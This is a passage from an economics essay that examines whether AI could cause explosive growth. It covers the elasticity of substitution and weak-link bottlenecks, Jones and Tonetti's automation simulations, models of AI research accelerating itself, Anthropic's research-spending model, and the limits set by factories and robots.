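But the fall in computers' share of income is too small to support a σ of 0.3 by itself. If the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, as in the estimate Erdil and Besiroglu cite, it falls by a factor of about 1,000 in 25 years. In a task model where computers do a fixed set of tasks, their share of income changes in proportion to price^(1 − σ). With a σ of 0.3, the share would have fallen by a factor of more than 100, to about 0.03 percent. Matching the actual fall would require a σ of about 0.95. Jones and Tonetti can keep 0.3 because computers also take over new tasks in their model,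 which raises computers' share. The fall is therefore stronger evidence against a σ above 1 than for any particular value below 1.

Falling productivity of capital is another sign that σ is below 1. In the private business sector, capital-augmenting productivity, a measure of how much each unit of capital contributes, fell by 1.0 percent a year, even though machines kept getting better. Young found the same pattern in other US data. In the task model, this happens because the same machines have to cover a growing number of tasks. If tasks are poor substitutes, spreading capital more thinly lowers its measured productivity.

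### What free cognitive work would add

The weak-link formula, which gives the gain from unlimited AI, follows from the production function in a few lines. Let ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, which is negative when σ is below 1. Group all tasks into those that AI will make infinitely productive and those that stay as they are:

Y^ρ = (improved tasks)^ρ + (other tasks)^ρ,

leaving out the weights, which don't affect the result. In a competitive economy each term's fraction of the total is also its share of income. If the improved tasks earn a share s, the other tasks' term equals (1 − s) × Y^ρ. Now the output of the improved tasks becomes infinite. Because ρ is negative, their term falls to zero, so new output Y′ satisfies

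(Y′)^ρ = (1 − s) × Y^ρ.

Taking both sides to the power 1/ρ gives

Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| Gain in GDP | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited software, s = 2% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| Unlimited cognitive work, s = one third | 19% | 50% | 238% |

(Jones and Tonetti give 18 percent where the bottom row has 19.) The third comes from assuming that labour earns two thirds of GDP and that half of this goes to cognitive work. The gain for software is small at all of these elasticities, while the gain for cognitive work ranges from a few good years of growth to more than a tripling of GDP.

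The formula leaves the accountants and programmers whom AI replaces with nothing to do. In an appendix, Jones and Tonetti look at a simpler case, in which people are equally good at every task. If machines take over a fraction b of the tasks, the workers from those tasks spread over the rest. Labour on each remaining task rises by a factor of 1/(1 − b), and so does output, in addition to the original gain. In an economy that uses only labour, b equals the income share s, and the total becomes

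(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)) × 1/(1 − s) = (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ)).

The exponent rises from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ). If s is one third and σ is 0.3, the gain is 79 percent instead of 19 percent.

In the actual economy, machines already do some tasks, and workers released from other work add nothing to those. Suppose that cognitive labour, physical labour and capital each earn a third of income, and that every cognitive worker can do physical work as well as existing physical workers. The table compares the outcomes.

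| GDP after unlimited cognitive AI, as a multiple of today's | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves, capital stays fixed | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Workers move, labour-only economy | 1.79 | 2.25 | 5.1 |
| Workers move, capital stays fixed | 1.48 | 2 | 4.7 |
| Workers move, capital grows as fast as output | 2.7 | 4 | 16 |

Jones and Tonetti's value of σ is therefore compatible with gains of both 19 percent and 170 percent. The bottom row is an upper limit, since many lawyers would make poor electricians, and nearly tripling the capital stock takes a lot of investment. But over a few decades people retrain, new workers choose different occupations, and savers build more capital, so the 19 percent is a better guide to a sudden change than to a slow one. The same formula gives both the bottom row and the surge from partial automation that Erdil and Besiroglu describe.

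### The same gain over ten years or forty

The effect on growth again depends on how many years the gain takes to arrive. In the table below, each gain arrives at a steady pace over either ten or forty years.

| Gain from cognitive AI | Total | Extra growth a year over 10 years | Extra growth a year over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing adjusts, σ = 0.3 | 1.19 times | 1.8 points | 0.4 points |
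| Nothing adjusts, σ = 0.5 | 1.5 times | 4.1 points | 1.0 points |
| Workers and capital adjust, σ = 0.3 | 2.7 times | 10.4 points | 2.5 points |
| Workers and capital adjust, σ = 0.5 | 4 times | 14.9 points | 3.5 points |

The pace of automation matters at least as much as σ, though debates about weak links usually focus on σ. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 multiplies the extra growth by about 2.3 if nothing adjusts and by about 1.4 if everything does. Shortening the transition from forty years to ten multiplies the extra growth by about four in every row.

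Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, include an estimate for σ = 0.5. Unlimited cognitive work could raise annual growth by about 5 percentage points (4.1 with compounding) if AI took over that work within a decade, but growth would drop back afterwards.

### Two simulations and three endings

Jones and Tonetti base the pace in their growth forecast on history. In their simulations, the economy invests 20 percent of its output in capital and spends another part on research. Research produces ideas, and each idea makes machines a lot better and people slightly better. Machines then take over more tasks, output rises, and the economy can pay for more research. Workers and capital move freely between tasks, so the slow growth does not come from the assumption behind the 19 percent.

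The two main simulations differ in how quickly machines improve. The first continues past patterns, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they did in the private business sector. At the start, machines take over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, a pace that would halve the number of human tasks in about 40 years. In the second, machines everywhere improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, as they did in the computer industry. They take over about 4 percent of the remaining tasks each year, which would halve the number in about 17 years.

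If past patterns continue, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent in 2020 to about 2.5 percent by 2075. Income in 2060 is only 13 percent above what steady 2 percent growth would have produced, though a gain of that size suggests growth passes 2.5 percent somewhat before 2075. At the computer industry's pace, growth is 4.2 percent in 2020, 6.1 percent in 2030 and 9.6 percent in 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060 if machines can eventually do everything. The figures through 2040 suggest growth would pass 30 percent in the early or middle 2050s.

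Each simulation has three possible endings, because seventy years of data on which tasks machines have taken over cannot show whether machines will ever take over the last remaining tasks.

- **Machines take over every task.** Output then depends only on capital, capital's share of income reaches 100 percent, and growth explodes.
- **People keep 3 percent of the tasks forever.** Capital's share falls to zero, because the human tasks become the only scarce ones. Growth eventually slows to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve.
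- **The human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.** Capital's share stays near its present level, at about 37 percent. Growth keeps rising for a long time, and whether it explodes depends on the strength of the feedback from research.

If automation follows past patterns, the three endings look the same for about 75 years, because whether people eventually keep 3 percent of tasks or none has no visible effect while they still do 19 percent, or even 10. Economic growth over the next few decades won't show which ending is ahead unless automation becomes much faster than it has been.

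Jones and Tonetti label the March 2026 paper preliminary, and their numbers have changed a lot within months. In the January slides σ was 0.5, and growth in the third ending exploded even if past patterns continued, though only after more than a century. According to a summary of their February talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), full automation would lead to infinite income in about two centuries. By March σ was 0.3 and growth no longer exploded in the third ending. In Jones's slides from May, growth in the computer-industry simulation, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", starts at 4.7 percent and reaches 13 percent in 2040 instead of 9.6. According to the blog Bayesian Investor, which criticised the paper in July, σ is now 0.2. A lower σ normally means slower growth, so other inputs presumably changed too.

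The forecast based on past patterns has been much more stable for the next few decades than for the distant future, where it changed completely. In January, forecast income for 2060 was 19 percent above the path of steady growth. It was 13 percent above in March and 15 percent above in May.

### How strongly growth feeds on itself

A single number, Φ (phi), determines whether growth explodes in the third ending. Suppose total output rises by 1 percent and research spending rises with it. Φ is the percentage by which the resulting ideas eventually raise income per person, once capital and automation have adjusted:

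Φ = r × (h + m × s/(1 − s)).

Here r is the returns to research, which Jones and Tonetti set at one third. A 1 percent increase in ideas makes people h percent and machines m percent more productive, and s is capital's long-run share of income, about 36 percent. The fraction s/(1 − s), about 0.57, combines the share of the economy that benefits from better machines with the extra capital that a richer economy builds. With h at 0.5 and m at 4.13, the value for past patterns is

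Φ = ⅓ × (0.5 + 4.13 × 0.57) = 0.95.

For the computer industry m is 9.96, and Φ is 2.06.

If Φ is below 1, each round of growth leads to a smaller one, and growth settles at a constant rate. Income per person eventually grows at Φ × n / (1 − Φ), where n is the rate of population growth. If Φ is 0.95 and the population grows by 1 percent a year, the long-run rate is 19 percent a year, but the economy takes centuries to approach it. With the 0.33 percent growth that Korinek and colleagues assume for the labour force, the long-run rate would be about 6 percent, and with a constant population it would be zero.

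Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. The value based on past patterns is so close to 1 that small changes determine whether growth explodes. A long-run capital share of 38 percent instead of 36 would raise Φ to 1, and the actual share in 2023 was 42 percent. The absence of an explosion in this simulation is therefore not a firm result. The slow pace is a much firmer result, because growth accelerates very gradually whether Φ is slightly above or slightly below 1.

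Jones and Tonetti estimate the date of an explosion by pretending that a single equation describes the whole economy:

dX/dt = g × X^Φ, starting from X = 1.

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth, with Φ in place of the exponent c and g as the initial growth rate. Its solution becomes infinite after

T = 1 / ((Φ − 1) × g) years.

At the computer industry's pace, Φ is 2.06 and initial growth is 4.2 percent, so T = 1 / (1.06 × 0.042), or about 23 years. In the full simulation the explosion takes nearly 40 years, because ideas and capital each take time to build up, while the single equation merges them. The formula is too crude to give dates, but it shows why a very strong feedback can still produce a slow explosion. An economy growing at 4.2 percent takes 17 years to double, and the feedback adds little to growth until output is much larger. If growth had already reached 15 percent for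 some other reason, the same Φ would imply about six years.

Another version of Φ shows how much it owes to the estimated pace of automation:

Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of total output.

For past patterns, Φ is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7) / 3, or roughly 1. If ChatGPT's estimate of 1.7 percent for the pace of automation is twice the true rate, Φ is below 0.6 and growth on past patterns never accelerates much. Keeping that estimate but raising σ to 0.5 pushes Φ to 1.3. The automation estimate therefore matters as much to the forecast as it does to the history.

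### The computer industry as the fast case

Jones and Tonetti describe their two simulations as extremes and expect the real course to fall between them. Critics doubt that the simulation based on the computer industry is an extreme. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that nothing in the model is specific to AI and that an economist would have recognised every part of it ten years ago. The model's parameters come from decades in which AI did very little, and most of its industry data end in 2017. Bayesian Investor makes the same complaint about the data and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

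The "Moore's Law Everywhere" simulation is also less extreme than its name suggests. TFP in the computer industry grew by 12.8 percent a year. Only about 4 points of this came from machines improving faster than workers, and up to 9 points came from the baseline, which includes better products. The simulation applies the gap between machines and workers to the whole economy but leaves out the rapid baseline growth, so it starts at 4.2 percent rather than 12 or 13. This omission is defensible because house building and nursing have no equivalent of ever smaller transistors. But if every industry progressed like the computer industry, the economy would grow much faster than in the simulation from the beginning.

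The simulation has income per person growing by more than 4 percent a year from 2020, much faster than it has actually grown in the United States. If the same process began in 2026 instead, everything would happen six years later, and income would become infinite in the mid-2060s.

As long as capital's share of income is stable, growth per person is roughly the baseline plus the automation rate divided by 1 − σ. With σ at 0.3 and a baseline near zero, 30 percent growth would require machines to take over about 17 percent of the remaining human tasks every year. That is four times the computer industry's rate and ten times the private business sector's. At that speed, half of the remaining tasks would be automated in less than four years.

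Coey suggests several changes that could make the model more suitable for AI, including letting researchers concentrate on the bottlenecks. In the model each idea improves all machines in proportion, while in practice a company that automated an expensive bottleneck would make a fortune, and the incentive to do so grows as other tasks get cheaper. But inventors have had the same incentive since 1950, when nurses, teachers and builders were already becoming expensive relative to manufactured goods, and the measured pace of automation already includes the results of their work. To raise that pace, AI would have to make bottlenecks easier to automate, not just more profitable.

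He would also treat AI systems as digital workers, a separate kind of labour that grows with investment. In the existing model, machines can already replace people completely in any task they are good enough for, and investors can build more of them. The change would therefore affect the results only if digital workers could do the bottleneck tasks, as a machine that can learn almost any task could.

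A more promising suggestion is to let AI make people better at the tasks they keep. In the model, either people or machines do each task, so AI never helps a nurse care for more patients. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at their remaining tasks by 0.5 percent a year, a number they chose by introspection. If AI assistance raised that rate to 2.5 percent, growth would rise by about 2 percentage points immediately, even if machines took over no additional tasks. Coey admits that proposing such extensions is far easier than building a model with them.

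### Whether the last tasks need people

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some work for at least several more decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal or comforting a patient with dementia at night. Jones gives two examples of how long the last steps of automation can take. Companies are still working on automating driving more than 20 years after a 2005 race between driverless cars. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because they do a lot besides reading scans.

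Bayesian Investor says he disagrees with Jones about growth almost entirely because he expects robots to do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030. With his own assumptions, he says, Jones's model should produce roughly the growth he expects. He thinks AI systems now learn well enough that robots mostly need more data, more computing power and ordinary engineering. He cites METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, and expects the rapid progress in cognitive tasks to carry over to physical ones. That is the weakest step in his argument, because METR's tasks are mostly done on computers.

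He also claims that σ stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour, but this is only partly true. If machines do everything, σ still determines how much the worst machines limit total output. Suppose half of all tasks go to machines that become 100 times more productive, and half go to machines that don't improve. At σ = 0.3, total output from the same capital rises only about 2.5 times, because most of the capital has to go to the tasks where machines haven't improved. An economy with brilliant software and expensive, clumsy robots would still have weak links, although it could build more robots, which it can't do with people.

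A separate objection is that growth may not depend on some human tasks at all. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, argues in *We Won't Be Missed* that much of today's work may be unnecessary for future growth and may never be automated. According to Fortune's (2026) account of his argument, AI would be able to do this work, but the work isn't important enough to be worth automating. Bayesian Investor makes a similar point about sport and dementia care, which may stay human without slowing the expansion of industry. Jones and Tonetti's model excludes this possibility, because every task is essential when σ is below 1. If the tasks people keep are inessential, economic growth could explode while millions of people are still in their old jobs.

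The objection is stronger for industrial growth than for living standards. A robot factory can expand without kindergarten teachers, but parents still need them and may spend a growing share of their income on them as manufactured goods become cheaper. Because GDP measures what people buy, a service can limit GDP growth even if it isn't an input to anything else.

Even permanent weak links leave room for a very large expansion. In Jones and Tonetti's second scenario, people go from doing 19 percent of tasks to doing 3 percent, and machines become infinitely productive at the rest. By the model's equations, this raises income per person to about 18 times today's level, not counting any improvement in the people themselves. That would be average growth of 2.9 percent a year if it took a century, or 33 percent a year if it took ten years.

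## Whether automating research speeds up the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti base their pace of automation on decades when people did all the research. If AI did the research instead, tasks that would have taken decades to automate might be automated in years. This argument combines the technical claim that AI research can speed itself up with the economic claim that faster progress in AI makes the whole economy grow faster. People who expect an early explosion often treat the economic claim as a consequence of the technical one. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, quote a version in which automated AI engineers end up "solving all the remaining bottlenecks to fully automating everything".

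A 2026 paper by the same four economists finds a singularity within six years. One of them, Anton Korinek, is also the lead author of Anthropic's scenarios, in which AI's help with research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, even in the extreme case. Each result follows from its own model's assumptions, which differ on what AI can do for research.

### When AI research speeds itself up

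Better AI systems do more of the research that produces the next AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on software, meaning the algorithms, data and code behind AI. A company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately, while better chips take years to design and manufacture. The paper, whose 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, defines an intelligence explosion as AI progress that squeezes years of advances into months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, 2026) reserves the term for AI capabilities that become infinite in finite time.

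The research equation from semi-endogenous growth, g = ν × R^λ × A^(−β), applies here too, with A as the quality of AI software and R as research labour. As before, λ allows for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so R is proportional to A and

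g = constant × A^(λ − β).

Growth speeds up if r = λ/β is above 1. Each doubling of software quality then takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With no duplicated effort (λ = 1) and β = 2/3, r is 1.5 and each doubling takes 79 percent as long as the one before.

Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that software improvements alone double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling after full automation takes that long and r is 1.5, the next three take 3.6, 2.8 and 2.2 months, and the infinite series of doublings ends in 22 months. The table shows results for other values of r, all with λ at 1.

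| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Software improvement needed before progress is ten times as fast | Time this takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200% | Never happens | – |
| 1 | 100% | Never happens | – |
| 1.2 | 89% | 1,000,000 times | 3.1 years |
| 1.5 | 79% | 1,000 times | 1.6 years |
| 1.9 | 72% | 130 times | 1.2 years |

If r is only slightly above 1, software would have to become a million times better before progress was ten times as fast. Software must have some physical limit, and nobody knows how far away it is. The speed also depends on the individual values of λ and β, not just on r. If λ is 0.5 and β is one third, r is still 1.5, but each doubling takes 89 percent as long as the last and a tenfold speed-up takes three years.

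All these times are based on research moving at today's pace when AI takes it over, but the pace might jump at that moment. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work. That is enough for 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the few thousand people whom leading AI companies employ in research. This would require expert AI to cost no more to run than today's models, and it would take all the computing power OpenAI has for running models, leaving none for customers.

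### What the estimates of r are worth

For the US economy as a whole, r is about one third. Ho and Whitfill's 2025 estimates for AI research, which Chan and colleagues treat as the main evidence, are much higher, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields. The 90 percent intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and only one lies entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues average the three subfields and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They calculate that about a year and a half after full automation, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today, if r stayed that high and nothing else slowed it.

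The λ of 1.40 looks suspiciously high, though, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Duplicated effort should keep that factor at 2 or below. If λ is 1 and r is unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

Growing computing power may explain the odd value. AI companies added chips and researchers at the same time, so counting only researchers overstates their contribution. Some ideas also bring large gains only when developers train with a lot of computing power. One example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. For these reasons, Chan and colleagues expect r to be lower than the historical estimates if the supply of chips stops growing.

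Other problems could push the true value of r either way. Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by counting the people who publish papers in each field, so their results depend on where they draw the field's boundary. Most estimates of r track how much computing power it takes to *train* a model of a given quality, but the number of AI researchers depends on how much it takes to *run* one. Most also leave out improvements that developers make after the main phase of training, and counting them would raise r. Economists have checked the equation only against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates it is now used to predict.

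### Experiments and training runs

Automated researchers would need chips to test their ideas as well as to think. Suppose a useful experiment takes 1 percent of the computing power used to train a leading model. If software becomes ten times as efficient, a company can run ten times as many automated researchers on the same chips. But developers will also train more advanced leading models, so a useful experiment will still take 1 percent of the same chips, and the company can run no more experiments than before. If the researchers could learn as much from experiments that stayed the same size as models advanced, the company could run ten times as many experiments.

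Chan and colleagues interpret the limited data in a 2025 study by Whitfill and Wu as implying that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to leading models. That condition is disputed. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the largest scale, but they already predict the performance of large models from very small ones, and AI might get better at such predictions.

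Training takes time too, currently three months or more for some leading models. In the example with r at 1.5, the third doubling takes less than three months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that capabilities can become infinite at a definite date only if the time per round of improvement shrinks towards zero. A fixed minimum time per round rules this out, however much each round adds. (Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, so an r of 1.5 here is 1.33 in his paper.) Companies can shorten the rounds by improving an existing model repeatedly instead of training a new one, but it is unclear how far this can go.

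AI progress could keep accelerating without reaching a singularity, as in Ord's example dA/dt = A × log A. Whether it reaches one hardly matters for the economy, because either way AI would become enormously more capable within a short time, and some other limit would then determine GDP.

### More AI researchers or better ones

Most of these models describe what Ord calls an efficiency explosion, in which the number of AI researchers rises without limit but they never become more intelligent. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates progress in *efficiency*, how much research AI does per unit of computing power, from progress in *capability*, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

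An AI company needs both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require people hold research back. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks. In Tadepalli's model AI progress keeps accelerating only if each of these two numbers is above 1:

efficiency returns = λ × η / β

capability returns = λ × μ / ((1 − σ) × β).

When AI technology improves by 1 percent, research per unit of computing power rises by η percent and the share of tasks that need people falls by μ percent. The elasticity σ now applies to research tasks, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. In this model, AI never does every research task, but progress can still explode if the share that needs people shrinks quickly enough.

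Tadepalli estimates capability returns from METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled every four to seven months. The estimate is 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate for efficiency returns is lower, at 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of the simulations.

Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations, so its rate of improvement is the most important thing to measure. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produces an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, and including them could only lower the 49 percent.

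### From AI research to ordinary work

Even if AI research accelerates, GDP grows faster only if the improved AI does something useful outside AI companies. It could take over ordinary work or speed up research in other fields.

The acceleration mostly brings forward the date when AI can do ordinary work. Suppose AI needs 1,000 times as much effective compute to do every job as it needs to do AI research, and all of the increase comes from software. At the present doubling time of 4.5 months, that increase would take 45 months. With r at 1.5, it would take 20 months, so self-improvement would bring full automation forward by about two years. If the gap is 100,000-fold, which is close to GATE's upper limit on software improvement after 2025, self-improvement would save about four and a half years.

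These effects are large for a 2035 forecast and small for a 2075 forecast. They also depend on better software being all that AI needs to do the remaining jobs. If AI can't do physical work without better motors, batteries or robot hands, faster progress in software saves less time.

### From AI research to other research

Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, argues that in other fields the effect of automating research depends mainly on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold research back. His paper applies this to fields ranging from cancer treatment to software design. The table below illustrates it with the kind of production function economists use for goods, assuming that σ is 0.5 and that researchers don't move to the tasks AI can't do.

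| Share of research tasks done by AI | Research output if AI is 10 times as productive as people | If AI is 1,000 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times |

When AI does half of the research tasks, making it a hundred times better adds only 10 percent to research output, but when it does 99 percent of them, the same improvement multiplies output by ten. Benjamin Jones calls this the "marginal returns to intelligence". Testing a cancer drug requires patients and years of observation, so the returns are probably much lower there than in software design. Chan and colleagues concede that even superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress very much, because scientists would still have to run experiments, build supply chains for special materials and comply with regulation.

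Additional research also takes time to improve technology. The next table assumes that research input throughout the economy jumps once and then grows at its old pace. As in the earlier examples, r is one third, λ is 1, and technology would grow by 1 percent a year without AI.

| Research input multiplied by | Technology after 4 years, compared with no jump | After 10 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
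| 2 | +4% | +8% | +26% |
| 10 | +26% | +49% | +115% |
| 100 | 2.3 times | 3.0 times | 4.6 times |

If people still did half of all research tasks and couldn't switch to others, AI could at most double research output, which would add less than one percentage point a year to growth. A hundredfold increase would add almost 12 points a year for a decade, but AI would have to do about 99 percent of the research in every field, including the physical parts. That share could be smaller if researchers switched to the tasks AI couldn't do. Duplicated effort, which the table ignores, would delay the gains.

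Faster growth could then pay for more research, but this feedback loop is weak if AI automates only research. A 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by about 1 percent. Spending that extra output on research improves technology by another third of a percent, the next round adds a ninth of a percent, and so on, for a total improvement of 1.5 percent. This fits Trammell and Korinek's conclusion that automating production is enough to raise growth dramatically, while automating research may not be enough by itself.

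### How weak loops can combine

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study how research in each field helps research in the others. Better software speeds up chip design, and better chips run more AI researchers in every field. They call this the technological feedback loop. They add an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

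A simplified version shows how fields add up. Suppose the supply of AI researchers is proportional to the efficiency of software, the speed of chips per dollar, and total output, which pays for the chips. Let f be the percentage by which research in a field increases when there are 1 percent more AI researchers. If AI does all the research, f is 1. If it does 5 percent and there are no bottlenecks, f is 0.05. Each field then contributes its own r × f, and growth explodes if

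(r × f for software) + (r × f for hardware) + (r × f for everything else) > 1.

Suppose r is 0.9 for software, which AI has fully automated. Progress in software would fade out if it had to sustain itself. Now suppose r is 2 for hardware and one third for everything else, and AI does 5 percent of the research in both. They contribute 0.1 and 0.017, the total is 1.017, and growth eventually explodes. (The values are only for illustration, and with a total this close to 1 the explosion would take a very long time.)

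In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. Automating so little of the other research is enough because the simple simulation leaves out bottlenecks. Without bottlenecks, unlimited AI researchers produce unlimited research in any field where they do any of the work. With bottlenecks, and σ at 0.5, infinitely productive AI that did 5 percent of the tasks would raise a field's research output by only about 5 percent, or 11 percent if the displaced researchers moved to other tasks.

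Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. The share of research that AI does outside software therefore has to keep rising from 5 percent, by enough each year to make up for the tasks that hold research back. Chan and colleagues note that there are no data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would slow research. The six-year figure is thus best read as the time an explosion would take if nothing slowed it.

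Forethought's informal *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each feedback loop can sustain acceleration: about 50 percent for software alone, 65 percent for better chip technology, and 80 percent for building more chips. The likelier loops are also slower because they depend on factories. An economy could therefore be almost certain to accelerate eventually but still take a long time to do so.

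### Why Anthropic's model gives 0.6 percent

In Anthropic's model, AI affects research only through the research budget. Korinek and colleagues assume that the share of GDP the country spends on research, 3.5 percent in 2024, rises slowly and at the same rate with or without AI. In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, and so is research spending. That raises the growth of ideas from 1.67 percent a year to at most 2.2 percent.

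The result is small in large part because the gains from faster research have little time to build up by 2030. If research spending stayed 32 percent higher forever, the stock of ideas would end up about 10 percent above the no-AI path, but this would take decades. Even if spending had risen by the full 32 percent in mid-2026, the stock of ideas would be less than 2 percent above that path by 2030.

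Research input rises by a third instead of tenfold because research in the model includes physical tasks. The model treats research as spending on ordinary output, which includes the same proportion of physical work as the rest of the economy, so AI makes research cheaper only as much as it makes everything else cheaper. This assumption may be roughly right for a drug company with laboratories and clinical trials, but it is clearly wrong for a company whose researchers mostly write code.

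The model also omits the feedback that drives the six-year result. New ideas make people more productive at every task, but they don't automate any task or improve AI, so the model can represent an intelligence explosion only through its assumptions about AI. The paper describes its estimate of the research effect as likely a lower bound.

If AI instead multiplied research input in every field by ten, technology would be about 26 percent ahead after four years, roughly forty times the effect in the extreme scenario. So the gap between the two results depends less on growth theory than on how soon AI can do research outside software, and how much of it.

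### What AI companies report

The best evidence on how far AI has automated AI research comes from AI companies, and outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that AI completed 26 percent of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. OpenAI says that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance. But in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

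None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. Code is only one input to research, and even if AI writes most of it, researchers may still have to wait for experiments or check results. Chan and colleagues also note that AI that does well on benchmarks doesn't always make people more productive.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a more useful standard, which is whether AI can accelerate its own progress without any growth in chips or human researchers. Chan and colleagues interpret the paper to mean that the productivity gains so far don't meet this standard, but that newer systems are probably getting close. They add that, according to some tentative extrapolations, AI will be completing months-long research projects by mid-2028.

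Tadepalli's model gives a rough idea of how much Anthropic's 26 percent could speed up research. If AI could do a fraction α of all research tasks, and the company had unlimited chips to run it, research capacity would reach at most (1/(1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ)) times what the human researchers could do alone. With σ at 0.61, this is 2.2 times at 26 percent, 6 times at 50 percent and about 370 times at 90 percent. Even 2.2 may be too high for now, because the 26 percent refers to work done under supervision, which is not the same as tasks AI can do alone. But most of the speed-up comes when AI can do a large share of the tasks, so if the share keeps rising as quickly as Anthropic reports, a modest gain today could be followed by a very large one within a couple of years.

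## How fast factories, robots and firms can follow

Even if AI research speeds up and AI can soon do every kind of cognitive work for almost nothing, GDP would still depend on machines, buildings, energy and manual work. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) treat physical capital, including computers and robots, as a poor substitute for the cognitive work that directs it. Once cognitive work is unlimited in their model, capital limits output, which then grows exactly as fast as the stock of machines.

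Some researchers think that stock could double every year. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they believe an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun. In their view, double-digit growth requires five things at once:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things machines make.
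3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. Cyber incidents caused by AI don't destroy much economic value.
5. Technology grows explosively because AI automates research.

### The industrial explosion

The case for yearly doubling comes largely from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes three stages.

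In the first, AI directs human workers, using phones or sensors they carry to watch their work and advise them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from bringing average workers up to the level of the best, threefold from running every firm as well as the top ones, and twofold from office workers moving to manual jobs. This is probably too high. The first and last gains together increase effective labour fourfold, but if machinery doesn't grow along with the workforce, the textbook production function implies that this raises output only 2.3-fold. Multiplied by the threefold gain from better-run firms, that makes a total of about sevenfold. Some of the gap between firms may also come from better products or equipment, which advice can't supply.

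In the second stage, robots and automated factories build more robots and factories. In the third, machines on the scale of atoms do the building, and small machines can copy themselves faster than large ones.

The second stage matters most for the next few decades. Davidson and Hadshar estimate its initial speed in two ways. US manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so factories could reproduce their own value in about two years. (These figures appear in the paper as billions, evidently by mistake.) Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less.

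Their other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive as the average person would do $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small share of the factory's cost, which is spread over ten years of making robots. If the number of robots doubled every year, new factories would have to pay for themselves much sooner. Allowing for this raises the estimated doubling time to one or two years, and cheap AI engineering brings it back to about one.

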